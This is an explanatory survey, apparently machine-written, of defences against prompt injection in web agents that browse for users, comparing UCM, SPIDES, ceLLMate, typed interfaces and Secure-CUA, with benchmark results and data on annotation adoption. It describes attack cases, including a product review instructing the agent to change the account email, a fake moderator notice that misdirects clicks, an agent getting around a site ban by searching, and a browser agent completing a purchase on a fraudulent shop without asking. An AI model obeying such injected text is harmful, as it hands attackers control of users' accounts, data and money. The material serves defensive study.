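# Protecting web agents from prompt injection without annotations from site developers

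## How web agents read a page that several parties wrote

A web agent is a program built on a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and the Browser Use framework all run such agents, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. Most pages they read have several authors. On a shop's site, for example, the shop writes the menus and buttons, customers write reviews, outside sellers write listings, and an advertising network supplies the ads. Any of these parties can write text meant for the agent instead of for human readers. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text or images where an agent will read them, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

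Some defences against prompt injection rely on each site's developers to mark which parts of a page an agent can trust. Others infer which parts are trustworthy, or don't need to know, so they can run on unmarked sites. Both kinds are designed around how an agent reads a page.

### The loop and the three views

An agent works in a loop, and *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes its core. Software around the model captures the state of the current browser tab and sends it to the model. The model picks its next actions from a fixed list, such as click, scroll or navigate, and the software carries them out in the browser. The loop repeats until the task is complete. The agents in *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, have only ten actions to choose from.

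A page can reach the model as a Document Object Model (DOM), an accessibility tree, or a screenshot. The DOM is the tree of nested elements, with their attributes and text, that a browser builds from the page's markup. The browser derives the accessibility tree, a simplified version for screen readers, from the DOM. Each entry in the accessibility tree has a name, a role such as link or button, a description, and a state such as checked or collapsed, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers. Many agents read this tree because it is more compact than the DOM and keeps most of the structure, as *WebArena* (2023), a widely used test environment for web agents, notes. An agent that reads a tree usually acts on an element by giving the number attached to it, whereas an agent that works from the screenshot alone gives the coordinates of a point on the screen.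 Some agents receive both the tree and the screenshot.

Consider a shop page that sells a kettle. It has a button that buys the kettle, a link to the customer's account settings, some customer reviews and an advertisement. (The example adapts one from Villa and Tan's *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for such pages.) A user asks the agent to order the kettle. In accessibility-tree form, the agent receives something like this:

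```
[12]  link    'Account settings'
[57]  heading 'Steel kettle, 1.7 litres'
[101] button  'Buy now'
[140] heading 'Customer reviews'
[143] text    'Boils fast, but the lid is stiff.'
[160] link    'Descaling tablets, 20% off'
```

The shop's developers wrote the first four lines, a customer wrote the fifth and an advertiser the sixth. The format does not record who wrote each line. A capable model will often identify the writer correctly, since the heading above the review is a strong hint, but a reviewer can write something that looks like a notice from the shop.

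Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, attributes the difficulty to agents' use of views built for other purposes: screenshots for people, the DOM for scripts, and the accessibility tree for assistive technology. Switching views changes which attacks get in but does not separate one party's content from another's. Text that the page hides from people can still reach an agent through the DOM, and a screenshot can include words drawn inside an image.

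Browsers separate some parties' content by origin, which W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines as the scheme, host and port of a web address. They generally stop a document from one origin from reading a document from another. If the kettle page shows its advertisement in a frame loaded from the advertising network's address, the browser isolates that frame from the shop's own document. The agent loses this isolation because it receives the text of both documents together. Even if its input were separated by origin, the reviews would still be mixed with the shop's own text, because the shop serves them from its own address. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and 66 of them on the median site among the thousand most popular.

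### Prompt injection on an honest site

Suppose one of the kettle's reviewers adds an instruction to open the account settings and change the email address to one the reviewer controls. If the agent obeys, the reviewer may then be able to reset the password and take over the account. The agent can open the customer's settings, which the reviewer has no permission to do. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority.

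*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this kind of attacker. It uses working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of a Reddit-like forum, and gives the attacker only the powers of an ordinary user. The attacker can open an issue or post a comment, but cannot change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what other people have written. The attacker's goals include changing the user's email address, deleting a project and adding an outsider as a project owner. Depending on the model, the agents of early 2025 began to follow the injected instruction in 16% to 86% of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability, which is a poor safeguard because it weakens as models improve.

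Most defences that divide a page into trusted and untrusted parts make the honest-owner assumption, which is that the site's operator is not the attacker. They do so because someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers directly and has no need to hijack an agent. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. They argue that any security guarantee depends on some assumption, and that an outright malicious page can do harm simply by loading. They also cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with good reason to keep their own content clean. This last argument is weakest for the long tail of sites that each get little traffic and that no defence has been tuned for.

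The assumption also leaves out fraud by the site's operator. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking the user. Separating the operator's text from other people's would not have helped, because the operator was the fraudster.

On an honest site, untrusted content is anything that the operator did not write and cannot vouch for, such as reviews, seller listings and advertisements. Nikolić and colleagues use this definition, and Villa and Tan use nearly the same one. Iqbal instead trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver. This difference matters when comparing the defences, because Iqbal would count a review served from a shop's own database as trusted.

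### Why the remedies for cross-site scripting do not carry over

Prompt injection through a web page resembles an older attack called cross-site scripting. In that attack, an attacker gets a site to include malicious code in one of its pages, typically through a comment or a profile, and the visitor's browser runs the code as if the site had written it. Villa and Tan call the newer attack "cross-site prompting" to emphasize the similarity. In both attacks, a legitimate site delivers an attacker's payload, which uses the site's own features to harm the visitor.

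Sites have good remedies for the older attack, cross-site scripting. The *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web-security foundation, recommends encoding user text so that the browser displays it as characters and never executes it. Where users may format their text, it recommends sanitising, which removes dangerous markup and keeps the rest. In an example from Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026), the sanitiser takes a heading that contains a greeting and an image with a script attached. It removes the image and its script and keeps the heading and the greeting.

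A sanitiser leaves ordinary words in place, since deleting them would delete the reviews. A browser only displays those words, but an agent may treat them as instructions, and a malicious review in plain English contains no markup for a sanitiser to remove. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes cross-site scripting, which exploits the syntax of code, from prompt injection, which works through the meaning of natural language.

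David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone could build a sanitiser for meaning. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C writes that databases and browsers process data and instructions differently, so a fix can enforce the separation. For example, a parameterised query ensures that a database engine never interprets a customer's input as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Filters for known bad phrases also fail, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that there may never be a remedy as complete as the one for database injection.

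Other browser protections are less effective with agents for related reasons. A sandboxed frame stops an advertisement's code from accessing the shop's page, but the agent still reads the advertisement's words. Browsers also require a user's click or keystroke before certain sensitive operations. This safeguard assumes that a person is looking at the page, which is no longer true when an agent does the clicking.

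### Why a click means nothing by itself

Some agents call tools that programmers have defined, rather than working through web pages. For example, a tool for sending email might be a function that takes a recipient, a subject and a body. Because the function's definition makes clear what a call will do, ordinary code can enforce a rule such as "send email only to people in the address book" by checking the recipient. A planning model can also choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted messages.

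A web agent issues commands such as "click element 101". On the kettle page, that command buys a kettle. On another page, the same command might post a public comment, send a private message or reset a password. People state a policy at one level ("do not delete my email"), but the software can only enforce it at another (clicks and keystrokes). Meng and colleagues call this the semantic gap, a term that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also uses. Rules written for the lower level are easy to get around. In preliminary experiments by Meng and colleagues, an agent banned from navigating directly to Hacker News reached it by searching for the site and clicking on the result.

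A defence therefore has to establish what element 101 is before it can decide whether to allow the click, but the evidence is on a page where the attacker can also write. If a defence asks a model to read the whole kettle page and pick out the risky controls, the malicious reviewer can write instructions to that model as easily as to the agent. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem. Tool-using agents largely avoid it because a programmer defined in advance what each tool does.

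### Making the model resist, or limiting what it can do

Some defences aim to make the model itself resist prompt injection. Developers train it to rank the user's instructions above anything it finds in a page, or mark untrusted passages with special tokens so that it can distinguish them from trusted text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that such methods reduce the risk, but that some risk of confusion remains as long as trusted and untrusted text share one context. The review also warns that the studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, which makes their figures hard to compare.

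Defenses in the other family limit what the model sees or may do, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes persuade it. On the kettle page, a program could delete the reviews before the agent reads anything, or block every click on the account-settings link while the task is a purchase. Ordinary code enforces the block, so it holds even when an attacker has persuaded the model. David C advises designers to put most of their effort into such limits. A product can combine the two families. Google's *Chrome Security* describes layers of both kinds for the agent in Chrome, including a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, that vets the agent's actions.

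Deleting the reviews doesn't help when the task depends on them, as when the user wants the kettle only if buyers find it quiet. For such cases, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can act but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot act. A controller, which is ordinary software, can pass an answer between them after checking that it belongs to a fixed set, such as "yes" or "no". If the quarantined model writes free text, such as a summary of the reviews, the controller stores it under a label. The privileged model sees only the label, though it can have the controller show the summary to the user. Nikolić and colleagues, in their basic design, let the quarantined model return only restricted answers: yes or no, a number, a date or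 a choice from a list. A malicious review might still make the quarantined model answer "yes" falsely, and the user might end up with a noisy kettle, but a yes-or-no answer cannot carry an instruction to open the account settings. The hard part on a web page is deciding which parts go to which model, and this arrangement assumes that somebody has already done so.

### Who could supply the missing information

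Site developers know which parts of their pages display other people's text, so they are the obvious people to label it. Meng and colleagues propose that developers publish an "agent sitemap", a file that explains what each kind of request to the site does. Somewhat similarly, OpenAI asked site owners in its *Publishers and Developers FAQ* to add ARIA labels, the markup that describes controls to screen readers, so that the agent in its Atlas browser could understand their pages better. (OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser, according to its notice *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.) However, ARIA labels describe controls and don't identify who wrote the text around them.

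The makers of a defence could instead write the information themselves, one site at a time, or leave it to outside volunteers. Meng and colleagues mention the maintainers of EasyList, a filter list for ad blockers, as people who might write such policies. The user could also approve or reject each risky action as it comes up. Willison expected this to go badly, because people who get many approval requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

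An annotation-free defence works with the page and the browser as they are, without annotations. An annotation is information written for a particular site to tell an agent which parts of its pages to trust or what its controls do. A list that the defence's own makers write for each site is also an annotation, and it covers only the sites they have written one for, so a defence that needs such lists does not qualify. The defence may read what developers wrote for other reasons, such as headings, class names or labels for screen readers, and it may ask the user for consent. Nikolić and colleagues call an owner who labels pages for agents an active honest owner. Annotation-free defences are for the sites of passive owners, their term for owners who are honest but label nothing.

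## What annotation-based defences ask of a site, and what they deliver

To help an agent, an active owner could have the kettle shop's developers mark the reviews as untrusted, specify who may read each customer's details, publish a list of what each request to the site does, or offer functions that the agent calls instead of reading the page. Researchers have built a defence around each of these measures. In tests with complete annotations, the defences blocked every attack that tried to give the agent a new task. Most of them are less effective against a review that gives the agent false information.

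### Marking the text to hide

Nikolić and colleagues need only one kind of mark. Their defence, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), relies on developers to add the attribute `data-untrusted` to all untrusted elements. On the kettle page, those are the review and the advertisement:

```
<p data-untrusted="true">Boils fast, but the lid is stiff.</p>
<a data-untrusted="true" href="/tablets">Descaling tablets, 20% off</a>
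```

When the page loads, a script masks the marked elements, which means that it hides their contents and shows a numbered placeholder instead. The script keeps watching the page so that it can also mask reviews that load later. In the tree form used earlier, the end of the page now looks like this:

```
[101] button  'Buy now'
[140] heading 'Customer reviews'
[143] text    'id: review:0'
[160] link    'id: advert:0'
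```

The agent can still press "Buy now" and, if the task requires it, follow the masked link. It never reads the reviewer's words, so it cannot be directed by them to the account settings.

If the user wants the kettle only if buyers find it quiet, the agent questions a quarantined model about the placeholder. The agent also picks one of the restricted answer types, and must give a range for a number or at most ten options for a choice. Software rejects any answer that does not fit the type and withholds the quarantined model's reasoning. The agent can ask at most five questions about any one element, which makes it hard to extract hidden text piece by piece.

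Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand to find out how much marking a real site needs. Each site needed 15 to 30 CSS selectors. A selector is a pattern that matches elements by tag, class or other attributes, so a single one can cover every review on a site.

They then tested whether agents could still do their work on ten websites built for the purpose, including a bank, a forum and a webshop. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required untrusted content. Three agent models completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it. The median cost per task rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, although around 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because masking removed clutter.

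GitLab was harder, and the agents solved most but not all of the 41 task templates that Nikolić and colleagues used there. Agents declared four templates unsolvable because each required free text from a masked element, such as the email address of a project's most active contributor. The agents could solve these tasks once the quarantined model was allowed to return text, provided the user approved it first.

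To measure security, the team used the GitLab attacks from WASP, the benchmark in which an ordinary user of a site plants instructions. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team strengthened them. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the issue containing the attack, gave the issues less conspicuous titles, and had another model refine the wording of some attacks. Without a defence, 17% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. A warning in the agent's instructions cut this to 8%, and UCM cut it to zero. If the labels are complete, UCM blocks these attacks by design because the agent never reads the injected text, but one missing label let some attacks through.

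UCM does not stop an attacker from making the quarantined model give a wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues searched for harmful cases on GitLab by assuming that the attacker controls every answer. Most of the cases they found only made the agent fail at its task, but two threatened security. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague, Marko, to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the masked project names, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one is "dotfiles" and stops at the first "yes". If an attacker's project appears earlier in the list and its name makes the quarantined model answer "yes", Marko gets access to the wrong project.

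In the other case, the agent adds the wrong person to a project because an attacker has registered a username that starts the same way as the right one. Both attacks require the attacker to guess the user's task in advance. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. Reviews are less of a problem when a decision depends on many of them, because the agent asks about each review separately and a malicious one cannot change the answers about the rest.

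### Controlling where information goes

UCM does not check what the agent does with the quarantined model's answers or where the agent sends the user's private data. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses both with information-flow control, an established technique that attaches labels to data and checks them before the data can influence an action or leave the system.

SPIDES uses two labels. The integrity label says whether the site's operator can vouch for an element, and the reader label says who may receive its contents. Suppose the kettle page also shows the last digits of the customer's saved card. The shop's developers would label the page like this:

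```
'Buy now'                             trusted     public
'Boils fast, but the lid is stiff.'   untrusted   public
'Saved card ending 4471'              trusted     user and shop only
```

SPIDES doesn't require site developers to label every element. An element without its own label takes the label of its nearest labelled ancestor in the DOM, and if no ancestor has one, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. Users must also keep a list of sites whose operators they trust. SPIDES ignores any labels on other sites and treats everything there as untrusted.

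The software around the model keeps a running label for everything the agent has read. This label starts as trusted and public. Before the agent sees a page, the software substitutes a variable for any element that would make the label stricter, such as an untrusted review or a private card number. The agent can pass a variable to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable. It can also reveal a variable, but the label then takes on the restrictions of the revealed content. Once the agent has revealed a single review, its context counts as untrusted for the rest of the task.

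Two policies use these labels:

- *Trusted action* holds if neither the agent's context nor the values it is sending contain anything untrusted.
- *Permitted flow* holds if the receiving site is an authorised reader of everything the agent has revealed and everything it is sending. In symbols, the site's origin must belong to R<sub>arg</sub> ∩ R<sub>ctx</sub>, where R<sub>arg</sub> is the set of authorised readers of the values being sent and R<sub>ctx</sub> is the set for the agent's context.

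A click, navigation or form submission on a trusted site must satisfy the trusted-action policy, because the user may have an account there and any click might use it. Typing into a field without submitting it, or taking any action on an untrusted site, needs to satisfy only one of the policies. One is enough because private data may go wherever the user's task sends it if no attacker can have influenced the agent's choice, and otherwise only to authorised readers. SPIDES asks the user to approve any action that fails these requirements, and never allows the agent to run arbitrary code in the page.

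The two defences therefore handle the kettle purchase differently. Under UCM, the agent asks whether buyers find the kettle quiet and buys it if the answer is yes. Under SPIDES, the agent has to reveal either the review or the quarantined model's answer before it can decide, so its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve the purchase. This prevents a lying reviewer from causing a purchase without the user's agreement, but the agent can no longer finish the job alone.

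Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, which they built as a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labelled the elements on those sites. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require the agent to move information between sites. It also has 56 attacks, half aimed at causing unauthorised actions and half at leaking private data.

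The tests assumed a worst-case adversary. In 50 of the attacks, the attacker injects instructions. Whenever those instructions reached the agent's model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's sequence of actions, so the model's own resistance to injection could not improve a defence's score. The other six attacks plant false data that the user's task depends on. For these, the test software used the models' actual responses because it could not predict their questions.

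SPIDES blocked all the attacks with all five models tested, and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. In one attack, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile belong to the same site, so the permitted-flow policy lets the agent type it in. The agent then has to click "Save changes", which requires a trusted context, but the message has already made the context untrusted, so SPIDES blocks the click.

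Against UCM, 4.6% to 6.8% of the attacks succeeded. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but between 43.3% and 63.3% of the false-data attacks succeeded. The overall rate is low because the benchmark has only six attacks of that kind. This is consistent with UCM's earlier score of zero on WASP, which only tests injected instructions. UCM also completed fewer of the ordinary tasks, about 43% to 68% going by Zverev and colleagues' breakdown. Many MicroNet tasks depend on free text, which UCM's quarantined model cannot return.

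With three of the models, undefended agents completed roughly 5 to 11 percentage points more tasks than SPIDES. With two Claude models, undefended agents completed fewer tasks than SPIDES; these models' safety filters sometimes stopped the task when login details or phishing messages were in view. SPIDES about doubled the cost of a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task. In the tests, an idealised user approved every legitimate request and refused any that an attacker had influenced. Real people tire of approving requests, as Willison warned, so the zero result is a best case for any attack that ends in a request for approval. The reader label also cannot distinguish between people on the same site. For example, it can mark a customer's message as readable by the shop's origin, but it cannot specify which of the shop's users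 may see it.

### Naming the requests a site accepts

Meng and colleagues leave the page as it is and look at what the browser sends. Unlike a click, an HTTP request to the site's server usually has one meaning, such as placing an order or changing an email address. Their defence, ceLLMate, takes these meanings from the agent sitemap, which gives each request a name and a description. An entry for the kettle shop, adapted from their example for Amazon, might read:

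```
request    POST shop.example/checkout/*/place-order
name       PlaceOrder
meaning    Submit the final purchase request
argument   totalAmount, taken from the order summary
```

The developers, or third parties such as a company's administrators, also write policies that refer to these names. One policy might allow PlaceOrder only if the total is below a limit. When the user asks for a kettle under $50, a language model picks the policies that the task needs and fills in the limit. The model is given only the user's instruction and the policy descriptions, so text in a product review can't influence it. The user confirms the selected policies, and a browser extension then checks every request against them. A cap on each order would still allow two orders of $49, so a policy can also limit how many orders the agent places.

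If the reviewer persuades the agent to open the account settings and submit a new email address, the extension blocks the request, however the agent reached the form, because the shopping policies don't allow it. But the reviewer may still persuade the agent to buy a different kettle for $45, because ceLLMate checks only whether the policy allows a request, not whether untrusted text influenced it.

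To see how much work a sitemap involves, Meng and colleagues wrote one for 51 of GitLab's project functions. They could work from the site's routing code, which already links each kind of request to the part of the program that handles it. Outsiders don't have that code for most commercial sites.

ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacker goals in WASP's GitLab tests when scripts carried them out directly, as if the attacker already fully controlled the agent. These goals all required actions that the user's tasks did not need, such as deleting a project or adding an SSH key. ceLLMate would not have stopped an attacker who wanted an abusive comment posted during a task that involves commenting. Checking requests increased page-loading time by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and by 15% with 300, which is small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

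On 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, the three models tested chose exactly the right set of policies at least 94% of the time in every category. Some errors came from confusing similar functions, as when one model treated a wishlist with a price limit as a shopping cart. The user also has to name the site. ceLLMate rejects "purchase a coffee maker" as too vague because it doesn't specify where the agent may go.

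### Replacing the page with functions

An agent that called functions such as `get_reviews` and `place_order` would not need to interpret buttons at all. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, propose giving each site a typed interface, which is a set of functions with documented inputs, outputs and effects. A model writes a complete program from the user's request and the documentation before anything reads the live site. For the quiet kettle, it might write:

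```
kettle  = find_product("steel kettle, 1.7 litres")
reviews = get_reviews(kettle)
quiet   = ask_quarantined_model("Do buyers find it quiet?", reviews)
if quiet == "yes":
    place_order(kettle)
```

A malicious review can affect the value of `quiet`, and therefore whether the order goes ahead, but it cannot make the program change the customer's email address, because the program has no step that does this and no steps are added once it is running.

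Piet and colleagues stress that the functions alone do not provide this protection. If an ordinary agent calls `get_reviews` and then decides what to do next, the function may work perfectly and still return a review containing an instruction to put something else in the cart. The protection comes from finalizing the program before the reviews arrive.

The same point applies to WebMCP, a proposed browser standard that lets a page register functions for agents. Each function has a name, a description and a schema for its inputs, and its developer can add annotations, such as a hint that it only reads data. That hint helps an agent avoid unwanted changes, but a function that only reads data can still return a malicious review. The compile-and-execute approach also requires more information than a list of functions normally contains. The model can't try a function out on the live site, so it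 needs a description of what the function returns, what has to happen before it runs and what it changes.

Six annotators reviewed 860 WebArena tasks to estimate how many would suit this approach. They judged that 81% needed only ordinary code and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret content, for example to recognise a dissatisfied review. None required a new plan partway through. These estimates are theoretical and assume a complete interface for every site. On WebArena's forum, Postmill, the functions that the software already offers programmers cover only 33% of the tasks. The approach also cannot handle requests such as "read my emails and do whatever my boss asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

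Several of the same researchers built a working version, an agent called Baya, which Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They wrote interfaces to four WebArena sites by hand, which took much more than copying documentation. GitLab offers programmers 1,028 functions but does not describe their responses. The shop's documentation says that product options are optional, yet adding clothes to the cart fails without a size and colour. Where a feature existed only on the page, such as voting on the forum, the researchers wrote a small program to operate the page and presented it as another function.

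Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An ordinary agent with only a browser completed 55.1%, and one that could also use the new functions completed 66.7%. So the functions helped the ordinary agent, and fixing the program in advance helped further. In the WASP tests, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% succeeded against the browser-only agent and 16.2% against the one with functions. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the browser-only agent and 87 for the one with functions. On GitLab, the only one of the four sites for which UCM had masking rules, UCM completed 75.3% of tasks, 17.6 percentage points less than Baya.

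These figures do not cover attacks that change the result of the user's own task, such as getting the agent to buy a counterfeit, which Chow and colleagues place outside their scope. They also leave building interfaces automatically to future work, partly for security reasons. A model that explored the shop to write `get_reviews` would read the reviews in the process, and a malicious review could corrupt the function that every later task relied on.

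### Rules written by the defence's makers

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) wrote their own rules for four WebArena sites. Each rule pairs a CSS selector with a trust label, and a browser extension uses the rules to mask untrusted regions much as UCM does.

Secure-CUA differs in the next stage, where a model that sees only the masked page writes a short program at every step. Each program ends in a single action and fixes which questions go to the quarantined model and how the answers may affect that action. In an example from Choudhary and colleagues, a shopkeeper wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The program specifies the field and holds the review as a sealed reference. The software inserts the review's text only after another model has located the field on the masked screen. If the review contains an instruction to use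 the title field instead, that instruction is copied into the description with the rest of the text and has no other effect.

Locating the field on a masked screen matters because an attacker can interfere with that stage too. Choudhary and colleagues showed this with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier agent that fixes its whole program in advance but uses a vision model to find buttons on the unmasked page. When the user asked it to upvote a forum post, a fake moderator's notice gave false positions for the voting buttons. In four runs out of five, the agent downvoted a different post, even though the program ran exactly as written. Typed interfaces avoid this attack because trusted code determines what each function operates.

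Over 6,000 runs on 400 tasks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, close to the 55.12% of an undefended agent and far above CaMeL-CUA's 13.17%. It took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Of its questions to the quarantined model, 47.6% called for free-text answers, which suggests that UCM's restricted answers rule out much ordinary work. Choudhary and colleagues ran no attacks on Secure-CUA. Its security rests on a proof that assumes the rules cover everything an attacker can write.

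The rules needed 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the shop's administration pages, where customers' names, addresses, orders and search terms appear in many places. The GitLab total is at least twice what Nikolić and colleagues reported for any site, GitLab included, so two careful teams can evidently disagree about how much of the same site needs a label.

### Who writes what, and what happens to the rest

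The researchers in these studies built the sites, labelled copies of existing ones or wrote the interfaces themselves. No commercial site's own developers wrote the annotations. The results therefore show what the defences achieve when the annotators understand the defences well, but not what annotations a busy web team would produce or how long they would stay accurate.

Suppose the kettle shop adds a panel of buyers' questions and nobody annotates it. If no labelled ancestor or existing rule covers the panel, UCM and SPIDES show it to the agent as the shop's own text, and Secure-CUA appears to do the same. ceLLMate does not label text, so the missing annotation does not weaken it, but it would also miss a new kind of request that nobody had added to the sitemap. With a typed interface, the agent cannot read the questions until somebody writes a function for them, which makes the agent less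 useful but does not help an attacker.

| Defence | What someone must write | Who is meant to write it | Amount reported | What happens if nobody marks something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | A mark on each untrusted element | Site developers | 15 to 30 selectors per site | The agent reads it as trusted |
| SPIDES | Integrity and reader labels, plus a list of trusted sites | Site developers write the labels, and the user keeps the list | No count given | On a trusted site, it counts as trusted and public. On any other site, it counts as untrusted |
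| ceLLMate | A sitemap of requests, plus policies | Site developers for the sitemap; developers or trusted third parties for the policies | 51 GitLab functions | An unlisted request gets no extra protection. Unrelated sites stay blocked |
| Typed interface | Functions with documented inputs, outputs and effects | Site developers or the agent's makers | GitLab has 1,028 functions before any additions | The agent cannot use it |
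| Secure-CUA | Selectors with trust labels | The defence's makers | 18 to 123 entries per site | The agent apparently reads it as trusted |

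## Why most sites will not carry reliable annotations, and why that matters

UCM, SPIDES and the other annotation-based defences did well in tests where researchers had written the annotations. On the open web somebody else would have to write them, and Villa and Tan hold that annotating sites by hand "does not scale". Traffic figures only partly support this claim, because a few thousand domains receive about half of all visits, so annotating those alone would cover that half. Earlier opt-in measures support the claim better. Even among the most visited sites, only a minority have adopted the security header that these annotations most resemble, and many of those have configured it in a way that gives little protection.

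### How much browsing a few thousand sites would cover

The estimate that half of all traffic goes to 3,000 domains comes from Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*. Xavier took figures for August to October 2023 from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates how many visits each domain gets, and compiled a ranking of the 254,661 most visited domains. Visits fall with rank roughly as a power law:

V(p) = 4.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> × p<sup>−1.19</sup>

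Here V is the number of visits a month and p is the domain's rank. The 2,000th domain therefore gets about 44% as many visits as the 1,000th. Xavier extended this curve to all 354 million registered domains, which gives 781 billion visits a month. About 50% of them go to the top 3,000 domains, 30% to the rest of the ranking, and 20% to the domains below it.

The number of domains that account for half of all traffic depends on the slope of the curve. Xavier obtained different slopes by fitting different parts of the data, and the number ranges from 1,342 with the steepest to 62,621 with the shallowest. The shallowest slope is hard to believe because it gives even the least visited of the 354 million domains 341 visits a month, and many registered domains have no website. The true number is probably much closer to 3,000 than to 62,621.

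This is a good argument for annotation, and Nikolić and colleagues build on it. They suggest running UCM on a list of trusted domains maintained by the browser's maker or the user, and using heuristic defences, which lower the risk without a guarantee, on all other sites. But people often visit other sites. On Xavier's figures, an average internet user makes 4.9 domain visits a day, about one of which goes to a site outside the top 250,000.

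The share of traffic that goes to annotated sites also overstates the share of tasks that annotation would protect, because many tasks involve several sites and a single unprotected page is enough for an injection to reach the agent. If half of an agent's visits go to annotated sites and each visit is independent of the others, a three-site task stays on annotated sites only one time in eight. If annotations covered 80% of visits, it would do so about one time in two. Real visits are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

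The most visited domains are also not particularly the ones people would send an agent to. Half of all traffic goes to five of the 187 industries that Xavier compared: search engines, news, streaming, social networks and adult sites. Google's main domain takes 79% of visits to search engines, and YouTube takes 61% of visits to streaming sites. In most other industries, no domain has more than 15%. Traffic to the sites where an agent would shop for a kettle or look for a plumber would therefore be less concentrated than in the headline figure. Agents may also browse differently from the people whose visits SimilarWeb estimates, since an agent can open thirty small shops to compare prices, which a person rarely does.

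Even the top 3,000 domains would take more than 3,000 labelling jobs. SimilarWeb generally counts a domain and its subdomains together, so Google's mail, calendar and support pages count as one domain even though their layouts have little in common.

### What became of earlier opt-in measures

Content Security Policy is the closest precedent. It is an optional header that tells the browser which sources a page may load scripts, images and other content from, so that the browser can refuse a script that an attacker has slipped in. Browsers have supported it for more than a decade. In the *Security* chapter of its survey of 17.2 million websites, HTTP Archive (2025) reports that 21.9% of sites had a policy in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier.

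Many of these policies do little against injected scripts. The two most common uses are to upgrade insecure connections and to stop other sites from displaying the page in a frame. Among policies that do restrict scripts, 92% contain the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which permits scripts written directly into the page. Injected scripts often take exactly that form. (Browsers ignore the keyword if the policy also contains certain stricter settings, but only about a fifth of policies use the commonest of these.)

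Popular sites do somewhat better. *Security headers study 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) scanned 7,510 of the world's most visited sites and found a Content Security Policy on 27.3% of them. If the top 3,000 domains adopted trust labels at that rate, the labels would cover about 14% of web traffic, or more if the largest sites adopted them first. The largest sites probably would, because they lead on other measures. For example, 67% of the top 1,000 sites use an older header against hostile framing, compared with 30% of all sites, and HTTP Archive found that this gap had barely changed in a year.

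Sites that try to follow a standard often get it wrong. One rarely used header tells the browser to delete stored data, for instance when a user logs out. Its three most common values, which make up 58% of those observed, are invalid because developers left out the quotation marks. For another header, Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy, 5.6% of sites' settings are invalid, mostly because developers confused it with one of two similarly named headers. The browser then applies its default, as if the site had sent nothing, and the developer gets no obvious sign that the protection is off. A misspelled trust label would also fail without any obvious sign to the developer.

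HTTP Archive's figures for mobile sites in 2025 show how much adoption varies between measures:

| Measure | Share of sites | What a site gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS encryption | 97.3% of home pages | Visitors see no browser warning |
| `robots.txt`, a file of requests to crawlers | 80% | Some influence over which pages crawlers visit |
| A bot-protection service | 31.1% | Fewer unwanted automated visitors |
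| Content Security Policy | 21.9% | Some protection from injected scripts |
| Permissions-Policy, which limits access to cameras, location and so on | 3.7% | Control over what embedded content can do |
| `security.txt`, a contact file for people who find vulnerabilities | 1.7% | Earlier warning of vulnerabilities |

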